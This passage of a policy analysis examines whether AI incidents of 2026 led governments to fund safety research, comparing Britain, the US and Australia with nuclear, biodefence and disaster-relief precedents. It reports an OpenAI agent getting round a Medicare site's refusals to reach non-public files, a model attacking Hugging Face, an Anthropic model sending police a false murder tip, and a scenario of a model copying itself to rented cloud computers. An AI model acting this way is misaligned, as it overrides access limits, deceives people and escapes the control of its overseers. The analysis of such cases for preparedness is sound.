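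### The incidents of 2026

Four events between June and October 2026 made the danger easier to see. The public learned of two of them long after they happened, so the table gives both dates.

| Event | Happened | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare statistics site | 18 June | Late September |
| An OpenAI model attacks Hugging Face | By 21 July | 21 July |
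| An Anthropic model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder | July | 9 October |
| Websites shut down after AI models find critical flaws in PHP | 22 October | 22 October |

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led indirectly to the Australian one. The company began a wide review of its models' behaviour and found activity on several Australian government sites. According to Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, an agent researching public spending on medicines visited a site run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, that provides statistics to academics. The site refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got round the refusals and reached files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patient records, only aggregate statistics and internal file names.

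OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. The agency that runs the site told Australia's cyber security centre five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable, though the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor".

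Anthropic's October report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed the false tip, which police had marked as spam. In this case, as in the two involving OpenAI, a model did something its developer had not intended. The PHP flaws, by contrast, were errors in ordinary software that AI models were good enough to find. Safety tests might have predicted that ability, but the immediate remedy was to patch the software. A finance minister could reasonably respond to the first three incidents by funding AISI and to the PHP flaws by funding cyber defence.

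### Whether money followed

The United States provided no new money for AI safety in the 137 days from the Hugging Face disclosure to 5 December. The day after the disclosure, Obernolte told a hearing that it underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. The attack gave him a better argument for that sum, but he had already put it in his amendment four weeks earlier, before the public knew of any of the incidents.

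The administration's response was mostly organisational. In September President Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement. He also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the risks, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support, but in November the centre was still getting $10 million a year.

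With their November bill for the Treasury and other agencies, Senate appropriators expressed concern that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks, and told the Treasury to brief them within 180 days of the bill becoming law. They left the department's main cybersecurity account at $59 million, the same as in 2026, according to MeriTalk. The briefing might lead to a larger budget in 2028, but it provides no money for testing models in 2027.

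Australia's was the only national government in the table to have its own website breached, and it announced reviews rather than funding. Albanese set up a taskforce, a forensic investigation began with help from the country's signals intelligence agency, and ministers moved towards new AI standards, which may require companies to report such attacks. Information Age mentions no sum for safety research. Agencies can usually cover the staff time from their existing budgets.

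Only Britain announced substantial funding. Its package came 95 days after the Hugging Face disclosure, about a month after the Australian disclosure, and two days after the PHP shutdowns.

Two days is too short for PHP to have produced it. When the Cabinet Office published details of the Biosecurity Lab at 00:01 on 24 October, the lab already had a legal form, a mission and four corporate partners. Company lawyers do not normally approve such partnerships in a day, and the Treasury had presumably been negotiating the Budget with departments for months. Ministers might still have enlarged an item at the last moment, or brought the announcement forward by a few days to catch the public's attention.

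The summer's incidents are a more plausible influence, since three months is long enough to change a Budget. The Straits Times says that the incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic had put pressure on governments, and AISI is an obvious body to fund after a model escapes its developer's control. The two cyber programmes also match the concerns of 2026. But the largest item in the security package is £165 million for biosecurity, and none of the four incidents involved biology. At least that part must have had other origins, such as older concerns about pandemics and about AI helping people make biological weapons.

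When incidents are this frequent, an announcement is also quite likely to follow one by coincidence. If any announcement within 30 days of a disclosure counts as a response to it, about two-thirds of the days between 21 July and Budget day on 28 October would qualify. A British AI package planned a year in advance would therefore have had a good chance of looking like a response.

The five dates for the British and American institutes provide a comparison for the 2026 package. The numbers in brackets are days since the shock, which is the release of ChatGPT for both 2023 cases and the Hugging Face disclosure for the 2026 case, on the generous assumption that the disclosure contributed to the package.

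| Case | Shock | Request | Law | First contract or grant | First usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce and AISI, £100 million | 30 November 2022 | 24 April 2023 (145) | Through the regular Estimates | First outside partners named, 7 September 2023 (281) | Tests of leading models, confirmed 6 March 2024 (462) |
| US AI Safety Institute, $10 million | 30 November 2022 | Institute announced without a sum, 1 November 2023 (336) | 9 March 2024 (465) | No clear date | Test of a Claude model, 19 November 2024 (720) |
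| AISI's extra £120 million | 21 July 2026 | 24 October 2026 (95) | None by 5 December (137) | None | None |

The British request came 50 days sooner in 2026 than in 2023, though this may be due more to the date of the Budget than to greater alarm. By 2026 the government also had an institute to fund. In 2023 it had to find a chairman, recruit staff and persuade companies to give it access to their models. AISI can now skip most of that, so the time from request to first result should be shorter than the 317 days it took in 2023, at least for more tests of the kind it already runs.

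DSIT's revised Estimates, which Parliament should approve before the end of March 2027, may show how much of the £120 million arrives in the first year. DSIT's original bid to the Treasury would be the best evidence of why the government promised the money, but governments seldom publish such bids. If DSIT asked for about £120 million before 21 July, the incidents changed little, and if it asked for much less, they probably mattered.

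## What decides whether a shock pays for safety research, defence or regulation

After the AI incidents of 2026, Britain promised money, Australia turned to rules and the United States mostly reorganised its officials. All three governments reacted to much the same failures by the same few companies, so the size of the shock cannot explain the difference. The response probably depends more on whether a government sees the shock as a threat from a rival or as an accident, whom people blame, and whether a trusted agency already has a costed proposal. It also matters who would receive the money, whether the parties disagree, and whether someone else can pay.

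### An accident: Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby, but some 140,000 people left the area.

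The industry had received a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the emergency water, but they noticed their mistake in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. It still had not done so when the Pennsylvania valve stuck open, 550 days after the Ohio incident.

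President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported at the end of October 1979. The commission criticised the plant's owner, its supplier and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. It also concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. On that diagnosis, the remedy was better training and inspection more than new science, and the government acted accordingly. The NRC issued no new operating licences until early 1980. It then ordered changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans across the country, and the electricity companies paid for most of them.

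Public research money grew too, but much less than after Sputnik. The NRC's research budget rose from roughly $150 million a year before the Three Mile Island accident to just over $200 million in the early 1980s, then fell by about half before the end of the decade. Much of the increase only kept up with inflation, because prices rose by about a quarter between 1979 and 1981. The most useful change cost little. The government already had a small test reactor in Idaho, built mainly to study large pipe breaks, and before the end of 1979 researchers switched it to studying small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island.

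In December 1979, about eight months after the Three Mile Island accident, the electricity companies founded and paid for their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects plants, grades them and circulates reports of near misses such as the one at Davis-Besse. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute worked because every company believed that another accident anywhere could close its own plants. Insurers also required membership, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a company that ignored the institute's advice.

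AI developers would find this harder to copy. Most American electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew about equipment such as valves, and regulators usually let them recover the cost through their prices. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete for the same customers. They do share some of the utilities' fear, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all AI developers.

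If an AI accident had similar causes, a government might therefore respond mostly with rules and inspections. But nuclear engineers already understood how a reactor behaved when it lost water, whereas AI researchers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. An inquiry into an AI accident might have to recommend research because nobody would know what inspectors should look for.

### A rival: the Genesis Mission

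President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by using AI. No single event prompted it, and its supporters have argued for it largely as a contest with rivals. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Congress that an adversary who adopted these methods first would be 1,000 times better, not 10 percent. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that by April 2026 he was naming China as the rival.

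On 10 December 2025, 16 days after the launch, the Department of Energy announced the first awards, $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories. It could move this quickly partly because it had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before the mission existed. A new competition took longer. Applications closed on 28 April 2026, and the department named 278 winning projects 85 days later. That was about half the time AISI's alignment fund took between its deadline and its first announcement.

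It is much harder to tell how much of the "more than $5 billion" is new. The table lists the largest mission-linked sums whose origin is at least partly clear. These sums overlap, and some may fall outside the official total.

| Sum | Purpose | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $265 million | AI at the Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons agency | New money, from the reconciliation law of July 2025 |
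| $320 million | First awards, December 2025 | Partly the same law, partly projects planned earlier |
| More than $500 million | Test sites and datasets from the National Science Foundation | The foundation's own budget |
| More than $200 million | Defense Department work in fiscal 2026 | The department's own budget |
| More than $1.3 billion | Defense Department work in fiscal 2027 | Money that Congress has not yet voted |

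The defence and science foundation figures come from FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The clearly new money, $265 million, is about 5 percent of the $5 billion total, and Congress approved it more than four months before the launch. The true share of new money is probably higher, because some agencies may have received increases that the White House did not list separately. But if the total includes the Defense Department's plans for 2027, about a quarter of it depends on a budget that does not exist yet.

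The administration also proposed large cuts to other science. It asked for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2027, down from about $8.8 billion, a cut nearly as large as the whole Genesis announcement. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the administration proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion while asking for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in the same department.

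Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the federal programme behind a grant he was trying to renew was ending. He then won Genesis money for designing genomes with AI (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). He already worked with AI, so he could adapt more easily than a scientist who did not.

Congress supported the Genesis Mission but not all of the funding proposed for it. In April, an official said that even strict opponents of spending in both parties supported the mission, but he could not say exactly how much money it needed, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. Appropriators backed it in June and asked for more detail on its costs, the geophysics society AGU (2026) reported. Both chambers then rejected the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office.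 A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

So rivalry with China brought attention and support from both parties but not unlimited funding, and it had not yet produced the money for the intelligence agencies' chips. Even the Senate's reduced figure for Genesis is nearly 47 times what Congress gives CAISI. The likely recipients help to explain the gap. Genesis money goes to national laboratories, universities and companies in many states, and about 70 organisations have joined its consortium, whereas a larger CAISI would mainly employ more civil servants in one agency.

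Very little of the Genesis money appears to be for AI safety. The White House described 18 scientific challenges, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and nuclear forensics, and none concerns whether AI systems do what people intend. Patrick McCray, a historian of science, told Riddle that the programme is fundamentally about economic competitiveness. A testing centre can still present its work as supporting competitiveness. The president's 2027 request for CAISI included tests of foreign models, which appeal to people worried about China as well as those worried about accidents.

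Three Mile Island and Genesis are only two cases, almost fifty years apart, and they differ in far more than the type of threat. Still, they suggest why safety research is hard to fund after either an accident or an advance by a rival. People want someone to stop the company from repeating an accident, and they want to build faster when they see a rival. Research on how models fail helps with both, but it is seldom the first thing people ask for in either case.

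### Rules in Australia

The Australian government could blame OpenAI for the Medicare breach, which the company discovered in August but did not report until September. The story dominated the news because Medicare is one of the country's most valued institutions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

On 21 September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of the most advanced models. Three days later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations that the world needed standards for AI. The government has since turned towards mandatory standards and a regulator rather than a large research programme.

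Regulation was a suitable response to the complaint. Walayat Hussain, an AI researcher at the Australian Catholic University, wanted companies to report such intrusions within 72 hours and keep records of what their agents had done. He also wanted the government to name a contact for these reports, instead of the public mailbox that OpenAI had used. These changes would cost taxpayers very little, and most of the expense would fall on a foreign company. Australia had already banned under-16s from social media accounts, so its ministers were used to regulating American technology companies.

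The public was also wary of AI before it heard about the breach. In a Lowy Institute poll in June, 64 percent of Australians said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34 percent said the opposite. The government had created an Office of AI in July to coordinate national standards, but Hussain said it was working on standards for data centres and copyright. Ministers therefore had a public ready for new rules and an office to coordinate them, but the office was not working on rules for this problem.

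A government that regulates AI still needs to fund safety research, because a regulator without its own testers has to rely on a company's word that an agent is safe. Partly for this reason, Alastair MacGibbon, a former cybersecurity adviser to Australia's prime minister, wanted much more money for the country's AI safety institute. The Straits Times puts the British institute's budget at about A$120 million a year, 16 times Australia's. Britain's economy is only about twice as large, so its institute's budget is still roughly eight times Australia's relative to GDP.

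Regulation can also raise money later. Under a 1990 law, American nuclear companies pay fees that now cover nearly all of the NRC's budget. An Australian regulator with a similar power could charge AI companies for testing, although companies might release their models later, or not at all, in a small country that charged high fees.

### Company money

OpenAI's $1 billion cyber-defence fund is far larger than most public budgets for AI safety. It is about 100 times CAISI's current annual appropriation and about six times the extra money Britain promised AISI. It is also a sensible response to one part of the danger. If AI models can find flaws in widely used software, hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers will need help fixing them, and OpenAI can start helping without waiting for a legislature.

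But the cyber-defence fund pays for protecting other people's systems, and it doesn't replace independent research into whether OpenAI's own models follow instructions. Companies have given much less to outside safety research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million, about 1 percent as much as the cyber-defence fund. The companies spend much more than this on in-house safety research, but outsiders cannot easily check how much they spend or what they find.

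Companies have also promised the Genesis Mission a combined $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar contributions, according to FedScoop. Such offers can make a public programme more attractive, because a minister can announce a larger total for the same public money. They can also give a government an excuse to spend less. Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026) reports that Gil defended the proposed cuts to federal science in April by arguing that AI was making research more efficient and that private capital was covering more of the gap.

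Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, by contrast, received new public money alongside the companies' credits. Whether company money replaces public money probably depends on what the company wants in return and whether the government was planning to spend money of its own.

### The United States and Britain in 2026

Visible harm on home soil did not decide which government spent more. The United States and Britain faced the same incidents, and two of the three models that misbehaved harmed American targets, Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police. Yet the United States provided nothing new for AI safety between July and early December.

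| Condition | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat that ministers stress | China, and increasingly AI-enabled attacks | Cyber attacks, disease and unsafe models |
| Blame for the incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic, both American | The same companies, both foreign |
| Agency | CAISI, with an acting director and a ban on publishing its assessments | AISI, with over 100 technical staff |
| Proposal | $20 million, $27 million or $100 million a year, depending on the sponsor | An extra £120 million |
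| Main recipients | A small federal office | An established institute |
| Agreement needed | House, Senate and president | Ministers, then a Commons majority |
| Substitutes | A voluntary agreement with companies | Company credits, alongside public money |

Public opinion cannot explain much of the difference either. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans and independents. In Britain, 72 percent of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in results published in 2025, said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Both surveys predate the incidents, and neither measures willingness to pay for research.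 Voters in both countries seem to want someone to control AI companies, and politicians could satisfy them without funding research.

The American parties mostly agree about CAISI itself, and nobody on the House science committee voted against making it permanent. But the spending bill that would fund it only narrowly passed committee, because the bill also covers science, justice and trade programmes that the parties are fighting over. A small office that both parties support can still go without funding because of a dispute over something else, as the Zika response did for months.

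Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 election, so they will write those bills after they take over in January. They have opposed the deepest cuts to science, so they may enlarge the research account that CAISI shares with NIST's other laboratories. But they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump's signature. They may also prefer binding rules for AI companies to research grants, and could easily spend much of 2027 arguing with the White House about those rules.

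British ministers had fewer people to persuade. Labour has a large majority in the Commons, the Budget was already due, and AISI could absorb the money without a new law. AISI's reputation probably mattered too, since it had three years of results to show the Treasury, while CAISI could no longer publish the work that might have won it support.

Two countries are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. Britain might have promised the £120 million without any incident, and the United States might have failed to fund CAISI even with a better-known director. However, the United States had visible harm, public concern and support from both parties, and together these were not enough to produce money within four and a half months.

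### Whether a warning shot would help

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a "warning shot", a limited disaster that persuades governments to act before a much worse one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to prepare the technical and legal means to halt AI development, so that they can use them if the political will appears. That advice fits the history of policy windows, in which proposals that existed before the shock did best.

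The economist David Tan doubts that a warning shot would slow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that are each deciding whether to deploy such a system first. Call the value of a safe system *V*, the probability that it is safe *p*, the loss to each country if it is not *D*, and the cost of deploying it *I*. The country that comes second gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are then:

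- First country: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Second country: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

Both countries suffer the disaster whichever of them causes it, so the term (1 − *p*)*D* cancels when a country compares going first with going second. The country prefers to go first whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*), which does not depend on *D*. But it expects to gain from deploying only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

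In an invented example, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the second country gets nothing. After a warning shot, both countries come to believe that each would lose 200 in a disaster instead of 100.

| Value of a safe system above which | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first beats going second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Deployment is worth its expected cost | 37.5 | 62.5 |
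| Going first beats going second, if each country thinks its rival's system only 75 percent safe | 6.25 | 0 |

The warning makes no difference in the first row, but in the last row it speeds up the race because each country becomes more afraid of what its less careful rival might deploy. Tan concludes that a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, either by penalising whoever deploys an unsafe system or by sharing the winner's gains. In the first column, a penalty of 200 or a 40 percent share for the loser would be enough to make both countries wait until deployment benefited them jointly.

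The result depends on what a country expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's model, with a value of 30 and a disaster loss of 100, the country that goes first expects to lose 6 and the other expects to lose 20, so each wants to go first. If neither deploys, neither loses anything. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in a RAND paper that Tan discusses, found that mutual restraint can be stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas the countries in his model already expect their rival to press ahead. The two models differ mainly on whether rivals can still trust each other to stop. A warning shot might affect that trust by bringing them to the negotiating table.

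A real accident would also change beliefs about *p*, the chance of safety, as well as *D*. If both countries lowered their estimate of *p* from 80 percent to 50 percent, the value needed to justify going first would rise from 12.5 to 20. This deterrent is modest, but it shows that a warning can affect the race.

None of this directly predicts what a government would spend on safety research. In the model, the probability of safety rises with research time at a fixed rate, and no one can spend money to raise that rate. Tan leaves that choice to later work. A warning shot could double a safety institute's budget without delaying deployment, since a minister can fund tests while urging companies to go faster. Britain did something close to this in October 2026, when it announced money for AISI in the same package as investment in British AI companies.

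In the model, safety research seems to help more when both countries have the findings. Suppose that two years of research give a 33 percent chance of safety, and that doubling the rate of progress would raise that to 55 percent. The risk of disaster falls from 67 to 45 percent, but the value needed to justify going first also falls, from about 30 to 18, so countries deploy sooner. If only one country has the findings, it becomes more confident in its own system relative to its rival's, which gives it another reason to go first. Publishing the findings for both would avoid that.

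### Whether money is the main shortage

If a government tripled its AI safety budget tomorrow, developers could still refuse testers early access or ignore their findings, and there would still be too few testers to hire. In Australia, Hussain's reporting deadline and a proper contact point would probably have done more to reduce the delay after the Medicare breach than another research grant. On this view, legal powers over AI companies are more useful than extra funding and cost less.

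A regulator needs skilled staff to use its legal powers. A law can oblige a developer to hand over a model, but the regulator then needs people who can test it, and they cost more than most civil servants. The NRC could order changes after Three Mile Island partly because it already had inspectors, laboratories and a test reactor. Funding also affects how seriously companies take an agency, since a developer has little reason to give early access to one that lacks the staff to find problems.

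Whether an institute would gain more from money or from legal powers probably depends on the country. CAISI and the Australian institute are so small that another $10 million a year would let them do work they cannot do now. AISI already spends several times as much as either, and an extra million pounds may be worth less to it than a legal right to test models before release.

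## Arrangements that shorten the delay

A government can prepare part of its response to an AI shock in advance. It can set money aside and decide what will trigger its release. It can also approve suppliers and research proposals, vet experts, and buy the right to rent chips at short notice. Several of these measures have existed for years in disaster relief and public health, with mixed results.

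The table applies these arrangements to the earlier invented example of a payment-network failure, in which the first working test arrived 730 days after the shock. The time savings in the table are also invented.

| Measure | Delay it shortens | Days saved | Cost in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Request | 7 | Almost nothing |
| Reserve fund | Enactment | 113 | Room in the budget for something else |
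| Contracts and grant panels agreed in advance | Contracting | 150 | Staff time |
| Roster of cleared experts | Delivery | 60 | Vetting and retainers |
| Option to rent compute | Delivery | 40 | A yearly fee |

Together the measures save 370 days, about half the total. The test still takes almost a year because the research itself takes time. The reserve fund, the measure politicians are most likely to announce, provides less than a third of the saving. A trigger could save more time than it does here, since governments sometimes take months to ask for money, as the White House did over Iran.

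### A reserve for epidemics

Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund in 2018 for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The health secretary can make the money available by declaring an emergency, or by finding that one may be imminent and could threaten national security or Americans' health. CDC has to notify the appropriations committees first and send them a spending plan within 15 days, but it does not need a vote.

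The secretary made that finding for Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), 44 days before the first coronavirus appropriation became law. Officials drew $105 million from the fund, which CDC spent on airport screening, quarantine and laboratory equipment, among other things. That was a little over 1 percent of the sum in the March law, so a reserve of this size can pay for the first weeks of a response but not much more.

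Before the fund existed, officials responding to the Zika outbreak spent time checking whether they could legally use Ebola money, and relied on private donations to produce advice for pregnant women in Puerto Rico. Health officials told GAO that preparing an emergency funding request alone can take two to three months. They also said that the fund had helped to contain Ebola outbreaks in 2021, but they have a stake in their own budget, and nobody knows how far the disease would otherwise have spread.

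Congress has continued to put money into this fund. It added $600 million in 2020 and smaller sums in other years, and about $549 million was available in April 2026, according to OMB (2026). But the Public Health Emergency Fund, which dates from 1983 and covers any kind of health emergency, last received money from Congress in 1993 and held about $57,000 by June 2023.

The older fund can be used broadly but has no money, while the newer one has money that CDC can use only for infectious diseases. An AI reserve could also be left without money or restricted too narrowly. If the law creating it covered only cyber attacks, for example, officials could not use it to study a model that had escaped its developer's control.

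### Project BioShield

Project BioShield was a much larger reserve. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, drug companies said they had little commercial reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches. Congress responded by setting aside $5.593 billion for fiscal 2004 to 2013. The health department could promise to buy a vaccine or drug up to eight years (later ten) before it expected delivery, so the developer knew it would have a customer.

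The first large contract, signed in November 2004, failed. The department had agreed to buy 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen for $879 million. VaxGen had never brought a vaccine or drug to market, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bush Administration cancels anthrax vaccine contract*. It missed a contract milestone, and the department cancelled the deal in December 2006. Because the department paid for vaccine only on delivery, taxpayers lost only about $1.5 million, for security upgrades, while VaxGen lost about $175 million of its own money. The public also went two years without the vaccine, which was a larger loss than the money taxpayers spent.

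Congress then allowed the department to pay companies up to half of a contract's value as they reached agreed stages of development. It also created an agency, BARDA, to fund the late stages directly. A government that orders AI tests in advance would face a similar choice. If it pays only for finished tests, small research groups may be unable to afford the work, but if it pays earlier, it will fund more failures.

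Most of the money that Congress took from BioShield's reserve went to developing the kinds of products that the reserve existed to buy, although BioShield is also usually cited as evidence that politicians raid idle funds. By the time the reserve expired, Congress had removed $2.291 billion, or 41 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. About 80 percent of that, $1.825 billion, went to BARDA for product development, $304 million went to research on biodefence and emerging diseases, and $137 million went to pandemic flu, while Congress cancelled only the remaining $25 million.

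According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, the department had been committing about $320 million a year, when Congress had expected $560 million. Moving money from purchases to development was therefore reasonable, though companies complained that it made the promise of a market less credible. Other proposals came closer to diverting the reserve to unrelated spending. In 2010 the House voted to take up to $2 billion from it to help fund a disaster relief and summer jobs bill, but the final law did not include the transfer.

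A reserve of several billion dollars for AI safety research would probably be diverted too, because the field could not spend it. A smaller fund, closer to the cost of a year's good proposals, would be less tempting to raid. Signing contracts early would protect it further, since legislators find it harder to take money that an agency has already promised. Neither step would make the fund safe, because the agency itself can also divert money. In 2022 the health department used $472 million from BioShield and a programme for radiological and nuclear treatments to buy mpox vaccine.

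Stockpiles also expire. The department had to buy 29 million doses of an existing anthrax vaccine to keep at least 10 million in stock between 2006 and 2011. Tests of AI models may go out of date even faster, so a government would do better to pay for people who can write new tests than for a large collection of finished ones.

### The Disaster Relief Fund

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays for most general disaster relief from the Disaster Relief Fund, which covers sudden emergencies and years of rebuilding. At the start of every fiscal year since 2023, FEMA has projected that the fund would not cover the year's major disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026).

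When the balance of its disaster relief fund falls below $3 billion, FEMA limits spending to the most urgent work (CBS News, *FEMA's disaster relief fund hits red zone ahead of hurricane season*). It has done this 11 times since 2001, NOTUS reported. In fiscal 2023, FEMA kept the fund from running out by postponing more than $8 billion of long-term recovery and mitigation work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

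In 2026 the fund ran down during a partial government shutdown that began with a dispute over immigration. The balance was $9.6 billion in February, according to Roll Call's *Disaster relief fund threatened as partial shutdown takes hold* (2026). By 3 March it had fallen to $4 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Security Shutdown Leaves US Short on Disaster Money* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Starts Triaging Disaster Relief as Shutdown Drains Funds* (2026) reported that on 29 April FEMA said it would pause everything except lifesaving work. The Senate had approved more than $20 billion to refill the fund, but the bill had stalled in the House.

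FEMA's disaster fund spent about $2.7 billion in the first month after the January 2025 California wildfires, according to The Assembly, and could keep paying for urgent work even during the shutdown. But mitigation, which reduces damage from the next disaster, is among the first things FEMA postpones. If one AI reserve paid for both emergency repairs and safety research, officials would probably cut the research first, so the two need separate funds.

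### Proposals, people and chips

Slow grant review can delay research even when money is available quickly. The BioShield law also let health officials replace normal peer review with a faster process for urgent grants of up to $1.5 million. Before 2009, the infectious disease institute made all such awards within 3 to 9 months of the deadline, compared with 9 to 18 months for ordinary grants. In 2009 its four fast-track grants took 18 to 20 months, longer than ordinary grants, so a special procedure evidently does not stay fast by itself.

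A simpler measure is to keep a list of good unfunded proposals. AISI shortlisted 41 alignment projects that it did not fund. If reviewers ranked such projects and updated the list every year, an agency could offer money to the best ones within weeks of a shock.

Governments could also vet university and company researchers in advance and call them up for a few months, much as armies use reservists. Short postings, like the "tours of duty" that Kratsios wanted, would make federal pay less of an obstacle. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the maximum federal salary at around $250,000. But many people on the roster would work for AI companies, which would need them during the same emergency, and some might have to investigate their own employer.

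For compute, a government could pay a cloud company for the right to rent chips later at a fixed price. Suppose, with invented terms, that $5 million a year buys the right to rent 3,800 chips for a year at $3 per chip per hour. The rent would total about $100 million. If a shock doubled the market price, using this right would save the government $100 million, so the fee would pay for itself if such shocks came more than once every 20 years on average. A company that expected all its customers to want chips at once would charge more.

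A cheaper option is to give safety researchers priority on a supercomputer the government already owns. One month on all of Isambard-AI's chips would provide about 3.9 million chip-hours, worth nearly $12 million at $3 an hour, though other scientists would lose a month's work. American agencies, universities and companies set a precedent in March 2020 by pooling supercomputer time for Covid-19 research.

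### What releases the money

Legislators could borrow a trigger for funding from existing AI rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes Chinese guidance with four levels of incident severity, a European code under which companies report the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a California law that requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A new law could release, say, $20 million for research whenever a company files a report of the most serious kind.

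That would make public money depend on what companies report. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that neither California's nor New York's laws would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident, apparently the Hugging Face attack. A trigger based on those laws could have missed it.

People would also have reasons to game a trigger. An agency that receives money after a severe incident may be too quick to call an incident severe, while a company that fears regulation may call the same incident minor. The infectious disease fund avoids some of this by relying on one senior official's judgement, which CDC then has to support with a spending plan. But an official who does not want to act can leave the fund closed. An AI law could let an independent panel release a small sum even if the minister refuses.

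Disputes over a trigger matter less when it only releases research money. If an agency spends $20 million on testing models after a false alarm, much of that work will be useful anyway, whereas shutting down data centres by mistake could be enormously expensive. Governments can therefore set a much lower threshold for funding research than for restricting companies.

### Preparing without a forecast

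A reserve can also prepare a country for the wrong threat. In the mid-2000s the US government based its emergency planning on 15 national scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. In an August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of bias with capability-based planning, in which planners work out what a government would need to be able to do across many possible crises, without estimating how likely each one is.

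The researchers covered four types of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each type they chose three either-or questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They found just under 30 in total. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model by cutting off its computing power.

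Raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Cutting off those computers would clearly help, but a government that had never arranged this with cloud companies might be too slow, so a rater might answer yes, no and yes.

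Raters thought governments could rarely improvise the capabilities they needed. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could do without preparation was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, compared with 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyber attacks. Public health and cybersecurity agencies could already handle part of a response, whereas few institutions have experience with a model that escapes control.

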